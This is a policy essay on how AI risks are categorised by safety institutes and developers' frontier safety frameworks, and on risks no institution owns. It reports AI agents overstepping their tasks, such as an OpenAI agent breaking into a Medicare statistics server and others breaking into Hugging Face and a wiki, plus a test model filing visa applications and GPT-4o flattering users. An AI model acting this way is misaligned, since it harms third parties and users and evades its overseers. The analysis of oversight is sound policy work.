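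Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The new name was an odd choice for that purpose, because campaigners had long used "super intelligence" for AI that would surpass people at nearly everything, and in October 2025 many prominent scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing it. Under the order's usage, the term also covers ordinary AI, such as software that predicts late deliveries, so a ban on "super intelligence" would prohibit that too. The order may therefore have made the campaigners' demand harder to express, whether or not anyone intended that.

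The term could still have a much larger effect if Congress gives it a new legal meaning. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition and to advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. Hammond already uses a narrower meaning in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. If Congress replaced the current definition in existing laws with that one, simple hiring tools and benefit-scoring systems would no longer be covered, and every agency that relies on the definition would have a narrower mandate.

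### Did the word "security" protect the work?

Kyle defended the British change by arguing that a focused institute could build up better scientific evidence on the most serious risks. He also noted that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. This is a reasonable argument for specialising. An institute that employs virologists and security engineers may not be the best place to study unfair lending, and it could lose good staff if it tried to cover everything. But the argument holds only if another office does the remaining work with comparable skill and access to models. A grant scheme for fairness research lacks the institute's early access to leading models.

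Another argument for the word "security" is political and applies mainly to the United States. In early 2025, "safety" was a liability in Washington. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the safety institute's first director had just left. An office that Biden had founded, with "safety" in its name, was an easy target for closure, but it kept its place inside NIST, and the AI Action Plan gave it further tasks a month after the renaming. Even Lutnick's hostile announcement preserved its tests for biology, chemistry and hacking. The new name contained "standards" and "innovation", words the administration liked, while "security" appeared in the mandate rather than the name.

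This argument is plausible but hard to prove. The big AI companies wanted a single point of contact in government, so they might have saved the centre under any name. OpenAI was still asking policymakers for more money and support for the centre in 2026. The security mandate also did not protect the centre's authority for long. When hacking became urgent that year, Executive Order 14409 left the decision about which models to review to the director of the NSA. An office that justifies itself by national security has to compete with agencies that have far more experience of it, larger budgets and better access to the president.

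Britain's institute needed less protection, since the Labour government had a large majority and was not trying to close it. Kyle may still have had the US government in mind when he renamed it. He announced the new name three days after Vance's speech, in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. The timing makes American influence plausible, but the government could also have chosen the name because it wanted the institute to do more work on crime.

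The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. In December 2025, it took a less contentious name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which contains neither "safety" nor "security". The new name suited the members' work, since they had already been running joint exercises to compare their test methods. It also meant they did not have to agree on which dangers the tests were for.

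### What changed with each name

The federal switch to "super intelligence" is the closest any government has come to changing only a label, since the president, the party and the legal definition all stayed the same. So far the clearest effects have been changes to websites and the staff time needed to make them, which suggests that a new name alone does little. But the order is only two months old, and officials take longer than that to build new programmes.

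Framing had more influence in the British case, where it worked through the institute's mandate. Kyle could cite growing capabilities as a reason to do more on weapons and hacking, but not as a reason to exclude bias. His decision removed bias from the institute's plans. The institute had published so little on the subject before then that it is impossible to know how much research the decision prevented.

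The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, and both kept testing for much the same dangers. By late 2026, the British institute was still publishing detailed results on the newest models, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped reporting on individual systems. Stable leadership and freedom from political control probably explain more of that difference than the institutes' names do.

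## How risk categories organise safety work at AI developers

Government institutes can test only the models that companies share with them, so most testing happens inside the companies. The largest developers publish safety frameworks listing the dangers that would make them change or delay a release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a framework.

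### From a heading to a release decision

A tracked category is a danger for which a framework sets capability thresholds and requires tests before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles biological weapons roughly like this:

1. Staff write a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. In this case, someone with basic scientific training uses an AI model to make a known biological weapon.
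2. They build tests to match. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and include problems such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure.
3. They set a threshold. A model has "High" capability if it gives that novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.
4. A model above the threshold needs safeguards before release, such as refusals that are hard to get round, monitoring of users and protection against theft of its weights.
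5. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A higher threshold, "Critical", applies even before release. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached it until the company had specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. The framework had no threshold for manipulating voters, however good a model was at it.

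A danger without a tracked category can lack all five steps. Silva and Oduro point out that most company frameworks have no threshold at which worse performance for Black users would activate a safeguard. The two exceptions show that a company can track discrimination if it wants to. The chip maker NVIDIA sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

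Companies also work on dangers they don't track. OpenAI studies bias outside its framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves concerns other than catastrophic risk to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But nobody has agreed in advance what to do if this work turns up a bad result. A researcher who finds that a model discriminates has to persuade managers to delay a product without the published promise that a colleague testing for biological weapons can cite.

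Those promises are weaker than they look. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one reason was that crossing a threshold had become so burdensome that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A tracked category can therefore discourage developers from making the honest measurements it depends on.

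### What the three companies have tracked

The table covers each company's own framework. It leaves out the separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote to comply with the law.

| Framework | Tracked dangers | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Hacking, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy | First version |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Drops persuasion. Moves nuclear and radiological weapons, and most of autonomy, to a research list |
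| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, autonomy | First version |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Names specific thresholds. Keeps hacking under assessment |
| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits AI research into two levels |
| Anthropic, February to July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Adds sabotage. Drops nuclear and radiological weapons, and all mention of hacking |
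| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy, biological weapons, hacking, AI research | First version |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, AI research, deceptive alignment | Widens biology to CBRN. Replaces autonomy with deceptive alignment, meaning AI that purposely undermines human control |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Adds harmful manipulation |
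| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Merges the last two. Adds lower warning levels for some dangers |

Even where developers use the same risk categories, the measures those categories trigger may differ. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that hacking is OpenAI's only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A High rating for self-improvement requires only tighter security.

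The companies have made opposite decisions about whether to track risks from nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind began tracking them in February 2025, and OpenAI stopped two months later. OpenAI explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It did not argue that the weapons had become less dangerous. Its explanation is a sensible reason not to promise a test, but it means that a grave danger can lose its category because it is hard to measure. Anthropic stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks a year later without explaining why in its policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to believe such risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

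Anthropic's handling of hacking risks is the best evidence that a company can act on a danger without making it a formal category. Hacking had never been a formal category at Anthropic, and in February 2026 the company removed it from its policy. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The company's July policy still had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic could apparently act without a formal category because its specialists had been testing models for hacking ability for years and its partners could confirm the flaws Mythos found.

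### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, treated persuasion as as serious a danger as weapons and hacking. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion, which still allowed its release.

In April 2025 the company removed the category. It gave two main reasons:

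- Many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, such as labels that record where an image or video came from.
- The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI now defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Persuasion did not fit the criteria.

OpenAI would still ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and would still investigate covert influence operations. It also kept studying persuasion and users' emotional well-being outside the framework.

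The new framework had five criteria for a tracked category. The risk had to be plausible, measurable and severe. It also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and the harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria persuasion failed.

Persuasion does well on measurability, because experimenters can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. It is also arguably net new, because a campaign could never afford a skilled canvasser for every voter. Severity is harder to establish. A manipulated election could lead to a war, but it would be almost impossible to show which deaths the chatbot caused. The last criterion probably counts most strongly against persuasion, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

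*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) provides much stronger evidence of AI persuasiveness than OpenAI had in 2025. AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results strengthen the case that persuasion is measurable and new. They do little to establish severity as OpenAI defines it, because getting people to donate to charity is very different from causing thousands of deaths. Persuasiveness is also not always harmful. Fortune mentions research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

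OpenAI's decision was consistent with its criteria, but those criteria were partly a choice. A danger that slightly distorts millions of decisions will nearly always fail to meet criteria designed for sudden disasters. The argument for society-level solutions is also incomplete. Labels on images don't help someone who knowingly talks to a chatbot and still can't tell that it is manipulating them. Monitoring is well suited to catching influence operations, since their effects depend on how many people they reach, but it starts only after the model is released. A company can test a model before release and also monitor it afterwards.

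### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" as a risk category five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the category put the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice. A representative told reporters that the company had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

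Google DeepMind (2026) published a larger set of such experiments the following March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group used material that did not involve AI, one talked to a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate them, and one talked to a model with that instruction. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again, observed what participants did and told them about the experiment. This design distinguishes how well a model manipulates from how readily it does so without being told to, a difference that a simple test of persuasiveness would miss.

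Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls manipulation an exploratory category, and accepts that it causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Google DeepMind took these as reasons to avoid very costly security measures, whereas under OpenAI's criteria they would be reasons not to track the danger at all. The two companies seem to disagree more about the purpose of a risk category than about how manipulation works.

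### Teams that formed, merged and closed

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff more often than its categories.

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 | Control of AI much more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and moved the work to other teams |
| Preparedness, October 2023 | Tests for the tracked categories | Still exists, after several changes of leader |
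| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for more powerful AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment, September 2024 | Explaining and promoting the company's mission of benefiting humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist |

Only the OpenAI team that ran the tracked categories has kept its name. This is consistent with the idea that categories protect staff, because OpenAI needs people to produce the test results it has promised to publish. OpenAI also publicly promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but no release depended on that team's findings. When Leike left, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

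Four teams are too few to prove much, though. Three of them closed or changed when a leader moved on, and OpenAI's research on alignment continued elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is also a counterexample, because it has lasted for years without a tracked category. The team studied discrimination in model decisions in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic researchers found that arguments by its best model were about as persuasive as those written by people. Anthropic did this research even though neither result had a threshold attached.

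Anthropic's other safety teams fit the tracked categories more closely. The Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous capabilities, Safeguards builds filters and enforces the usage policy, and Alignment Science studies whether models pursue unintended goals. In March 2026 the company combined the red team, Societal Impacts and its economic researchers in a new Anthropic Institute. The institute studies jobs as well as weapons, although of the two the scaling policy covers only weapons.

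Google DeepMind has one group for AI safety and alignment and others for responsibility, policy and the safety of its Gemini products. Google DeepMind (2025) named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that would review the response when a model neared a threshold. The 2026 version describes only a general governance structure. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that outsiders can no longer tell who could block a release. The public may therefore be unable to identify who is responsible for a risk, even if the company tracks it.

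### Did the teams create the categories?

In several cases, developers began safety work before they published a risk framework. Anthropic spent six months testing its models for biological risk before it published its first framework. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team two months before the framework, and said then that the team would work on persuasion, hacking, CBRN weapons and self-copying models.

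Google DeepMind is an even clearer example of a developer whose categories partly reflected what its staff could already test for. When it tracked only biological weapons, the company said that it was already testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and might add them later (Google DeepMind, 2024). It added them nine months later. Its researchers had also tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception in early 2024, well before manipulation became a category.

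Developers' lists of risk categories look similar partly because developers copy one another. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had informed its five criteria and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards resembled Anthropic's. Agreement between the three companies is therefore weaker evidence of danger than three independent assessments would be.

OpenAI's public vocabulary changed over the same period. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles on the company's website. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year. The raw counts partly reflect how much OpenAI published, and a company can study fairness without using the word "ethics". Still, they suggest that a proposal about safety would have sounded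 more familiar to managers than one about justice.

Risk categories also influenced the work that developers did. After OpenAI removed persuasion from its categories, its reports on new models no longer had to rate them for it, although nothing suggested that models had become less persuasive. The old rating had never stopped a release, so the only known effect of removing it was the loss of a regular public measurement. Most dangers probably got onto the lists because staff and tests for them already existed, and the lists then helped determine which tests the company had to repeat for every model.

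### How company categories became law, and came back

The companies' voluntary frameworks soon influenced legislation. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks like Anthropic's. Williams and Freund describe such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Because these laws partly made existing practice mandatory, they were less likely to cover dangers that companies had not learned to test for.

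The rules then shaped later frameworks. METR (2025) published a model framework for developers to adapt, drawn mainly from Europe's Code of Practice and secondarily from company policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It uses the European code's four categories, and its definition of systemic risk includes California's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is far lower than the one in the company's own framework.

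As a result, OpenAI brought back persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation", though the law evidently didn't restore much of the work on it. The European drafters had included the category while OpenAI still tracked persuasion, and they kept it after OpenAI stopped. OpenAI set capability tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It called its approach "exploratory" and again preferred monitoring after release to testing before it.

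Anthropic also keeps its legal duties in a separate document, so that its scaling policy can concentrate on the risks the company considers most serious. Developers therefore have two lists of risks, and their own can change faster. Anthropic could remove nuclear weapons from its own policy in a single update, but as a signatory of the European code it must still assess CBRN risks until regulators revise the code. OpenAI (2026) emphasises that its own framework remains the foundation of its approach, so a developer's own list may still influence its engineers more.

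Keeping the list of risks stable can make it harder for a company to drop an inconvenient test. It could be harmful if the first lists were wrong, because companies now have staff, software and compliance documents built around them. A regulator who wanted to add discrimination would have to ask for new tests, whereas companies already run tests for the risks on the existing list. The list can still grow, since developers following the code must also look for other systemic risks.

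The law also complicates the comparison between Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind adopted the exact term "harmful manipulation" two months after the final European code did, and it has no separate compliance framework, so its main framework must also cover compliance. Flynn and colleagues cite research rather than regulation as the basis for the change, and the company had been studying the subject for more than a year, but both may have played a part. OpenAI had signed the same code, though, and had once been a leader in tracking persuasion. By mid-2026 both companies had the category, but only Google DeepMind had published a capability threshold for it.

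## AI risks that no institution is responsible for

An orphaned risk is a recognised danger that no institution has both the duty and the means to handle. A danger can become orphaned when a developer stops tracking it or a minister removes it from an institute's work, if no other organisation is dealing with it. For example, an institute may have skilled testers but no instruction to look for the danger, and a regulator with a legal duty to address it may lack access to the models.

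### Orphaned, small, disputed or postponed

Organisations also neglect dangers for better reasons. Some dangers are too small to need a dedicated office, such as chatbots that give bad advice about houseplants. Others are disputed, and researchers must establish that they exist before anyone can sensibly take charge of them. An institution may also have the duty and the means to act but decide to deal with something worse first. That decision may be wrong, but somebody made it and can explain it. A rough test is whether a parliamentary committee could agree on whom to summon if the harm occurred. If it couldn't, probably no institution is responsible for the risk.

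A risk can lose its owner, or never get one, in four main ways.

| Way of being orphaned | How it happens | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | The danger is new, and no law or office covers it | A new duty for a particular office |
| Several owners who wait for one another | The danger touches several mandates, and each office expects another to act | One office that leads |
| Harm below every threshold | Each case is too small to trigger a rule, though the total is large | Rules that count accumulated harm |
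| Exclusion by mandate | An office could do the work, but its instructions rule it out | A named replacement with money and staff |

Suppose a chatbot talks ten million people into wasting $200 each. The total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold for property damage in the American frontier AI laws. But those laws count only damage from a single incident, and hardly anybody would sue over $200.

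### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to look into spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister gave to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. It got a statistics server to run its commands without a password and read both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

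Officials could have put the breach under at least four headings, each with its own answer to who should have reported it.

| Label | What fits | What doesn't fit | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The agent broke into a government server | Nobody meant to attack Australia | The agency that runs the server, once it knows |
| Privacy breach | The server belonged to a health scheme | It held aggregate statistics, not patients' records | Whoever holds the data, if personal information leaks |
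| Product fault | The system did something its maker did not intend | OpenAI had not released this version to customers | Probably nobody |
| Loss of control | The agent went far beyond its task | Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to stop it | The developer, but Australia had no such duty |

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the case use two labels, describing "mis-aligned activity" that resulted in a cyber incident. This seems about right, since the first label fits the cause and the second fits the effect. But the word "misaligned" isn't neutral. Dana McKay of RMIT University, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called it a bit disingenuous, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. In Stone's terms, McKay was alleging carelessness in what OpenAI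 presented as an accident.

Australia already had many reporting duties, which depended on the kind of data or business involved. Wotton Kearney's *2025 WK Cyber Reporting Obligations Guide* (2025) lists them by regulator. A breach of the national health-record system must be reported to two bodies, and a bank that suspects terrorist financing must tell a third within 24 hours. None of these duties obviously covered an American developer whose agent had read some program files. California's reporting law would not have helped much either, because it covers incidents linked to death, injury or catastrophic risk, and developers report them to California.

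Criminal law was an equally poor fit. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about similar break-ins that July, noted that prosecutors must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access. An agent has no legal personality, and the developer can truthfully say it never wanted a break-in.

OpenAI took 54 days to notice and record the breach, which it did by 12 August after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the wait and the email address it used.

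A legal duty to report would have shortened the 29 days and perhaps the nine. It would not have shortened the 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Monitoring was therefore a larger gap than reporting, and the Medicare case was not unusual in this respect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online store of AI models and data, only a week after it happened.

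By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. It rated two of the latest as critical, yet had not found or disclosed them for months (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Meta, like Anthropic, had admitted that its models hacked real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Sometimes the gap came less from how risks were classified than from a company's interest in keeping quiet. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Even a perfectly defined risk category would not have fixed this, though a penalty for failing to disclose the incident might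 have.

Within the Australian government, the problem seems to be more that several bodies share responsibility and none leads. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that officials had good procedures for malicious cyber activity, but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The cybersecurity staff who first read OpenAI's email followed their procedures by checking that the flaw was real and fixing it.

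The government's response in November was ambitious for an incident whose direct effects Albanese called minor. It promised a dedicated AI safety regulator and penalties for developers that do not "rapidly" report incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, under which prosecutors could show that a company had not taken reasonable steps instead of proving that it meant harm. Developers would also have to assess risks and let third parties evaluate their models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. If parliament passes the laws as planned in 2027, Australia will have an institution responsible for dealing with break-ins by AI agents.

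### Flattery and emotional dependence

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even when they described foolish or dangerous plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could have supported them, so it released the update.

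Flattery is hard for a company to notice because users like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 percent more often than other people did. In its experiments, people who received flattering advice about a quarrel became less willing to resolve it, but they rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the model again.

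Whether chatbots make people dependent is less certain. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. At the end, those who had used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people. The company then added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, but it still had no capability threshold for dependence like the one it sets for hacking.

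Courts acted before most regulators did. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including that the chatbot was a defective product, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025. Lawsuits can compensate families and deter companies, but they require a plaintiff with a serious, provable injury.

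The first rules have similar limits. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. New York has a comparable law. Draft rules issued by China's internet regulator in December 2025 go further and would require companies to monitor both adults and children for signs of dependence and intervene. In the United States, teenagers and people in crisis now have some protection, but there is little for an adult who gradually hands over their judgement to a flattering chatbot, because no single event triggers a rule.

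### Where Britain's bias work went

Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias because a minister, Peter Kyle, told it to, which makes this a case of exclusion by mandate. In his letter, Kyle named only one replacement, the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

The challenge was a grant competition the government launched in October 2023. It offered up to £400,000 in total, with a limit of £130,000 per project. Four projects won in May 2024, nine months before Kyle's letter, and dealt with subjects such as automated CV screening and warning systems in hospitals. The institute's budget is around $80 million a year, more than a hundred times the competition's total funding. The competition had no permanent team of researchers, and its winners had no arrangement to test leading models before release.

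So the named replacement was not comparable to the institute, though it may have matched the institute's limited work on bias.

Two British regulators also cover discrimination by AI, and both have legal powers that the institute never had. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, audited several makers of AI recruitment tools in 2024. It made almost 300 recommendations after finding problems such as tools that guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. In June 2025 it made automated decisions in recruitment and public services a priority. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law, but for years its budget for the whole subject, from disabled access to equal pay, has been about £17 million a year.

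In Britain, an institution is therefore still responsible for bias in a particular hiring tool, but no institution with early access to a frontier model is responsible for bias in the model before anyone builds a tool on it. The five employers whose tools share a flaw would go unnoticed in London much as they would in Berlin.

### Power that moves without an incident

A gradual loss of human influence is the hardest of these dangers to assign to anyone because, unlike the Medicare breach, it would not happen on a particular date.

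*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI systems could take over more and more of these roles.
3. The pressure to serve people would then weaken, even if no AI system ever disobeyed.
4. Losses in one area would make losses in another more likely, for instance if companies that no longer needed many workers used their wealth to influence laws.

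The third step is the most questionable, because people would still have votes and property and could use AI advisers to defend both. The counterargument is that votes and property depend on institutions that would have less and less reason to respect them. Nobody can settle this with present evidence, so for part of this risk, the problem is disagreement over whether it is real rather than the lack of a responsible institution.

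Suppose officials at one benefits office overturn one in five of an AI system's recommendations, and a year later only one in twenty. The office then stops training staff to decide cases without the system, because they rarely need to. Each step saves money and may reduce errors, but by the end the officials could not go back to making the decisions themselves if they wanted to. If a single company supplies the system, it also gains leverage over the government that no minister decided to give it.

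A competition regulator could examine the supplier's market share, an auditor could check the contract, and a labour ministry could count the lost jobs, but none of them would normally ask whether the office could still work without the system. Somebody could measure that by recording how often officials overturn a recommendation or by switching the system off for a week. Europe's Code of Practice mentions concentration of power among the issues developers should consider, but a developer has a conflict of interest in guarding against its own influence.

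### Specialists and general powers

Kyle's argument that specialists do better work is still the best defence of narrow mandates. Britain's institute could judge Claude Mythos within days because it had spent years building hacking tests. A broad mandate also does not guarantee broad attention. FEMA was supposed to prepare for all hazards, but after 2001 most of the grants went to preparing for terrorism.

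When institutions specialise, someone needs to notice the risks that fall outside all of their mandates and pass them to an institution that can take them on. A defender of specialisation might object to giving up the hacking tests for a general office that did everything badly. That objection seems right, but it concerns how well institutions work within their mandates, not the risks that fall between them.

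A regulator with general powers can sometimes address a risk that no institution is responsible for without a new law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of almost any kind. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission could make these demands even though Congress had passed no law on rogue agents.

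The Federal Trade Commission's definition of unfairness fits some of these risks well. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the commission's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a great many people can be substantial, so the definition might cover a loss of $200 by each of ten million users. But the statement normally excludes purely emotional harm, which is most of what an adult who is dependent on an AI system suffers.

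General powers have other drawbacks. The commission usually investigates after the damage is done. Services Australia was also not a consumer of anything OpenAI sold. Companies can't easily predict what "unfair" will mean for such a new technology. An agency with almost free choice of targets may choose them for political reasons, or lose interest when its leaders change.

### The Super Intelligence Force

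The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, and its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff. The group must also produce a report that determines the federal government's responsibility for AI, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In principle, that report could address who should handle the risks that no institution is responsible for.

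Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the first official meeting on 15 October, which gives the group until about mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- "model control and accountability"

The last heading goes beyond the June order's focus on hacking ability. The group also assigned Michael to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and tricks that defeat their safeguards. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, an incident that immigration officials, a cybersecurity agency and a consumer regulator could each have left to the others.

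A body like this can help when several agencies have a claim and none leads. It helps much less where no agency has the power to act, since the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the accord behind that threat is voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding". The report's subjects also leave out discrimination, emotional dependence and the slow transfer of decisions to machines, unless the advisers interpret "accountability" very broadly. Ferguson could raise the first two from the commission's own work. But three of the four leaders come from intelligence, defence and personnel management, so such matters seem somewhat unlikely to take up much of the 120 days.

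### Which risks found an owner

The agent break-ins are close to a test of what happens when a danger changes but its label stays the same. Australian officials handled an AI agent that had no malice under a category meant for malicious hackers. The old category delayed them by days, while OpenAI's failure to notice the breach caused a delay of almost two months. Within five months of the breach, the government was proposing a new regulator. Categories that can be adapted this quickly can't explain much neglect, at least when a foreign company has embarrassed a prime minister.

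Australia and the United States also responded differently to the same kind of incident. Australia planned penalties, while the United States responded with a voluntary accord. Their circumstances differed more than the labels they used. Australia was a victim and has no frontier developer to protect, whereas Trump had America's lead in AI to protect.

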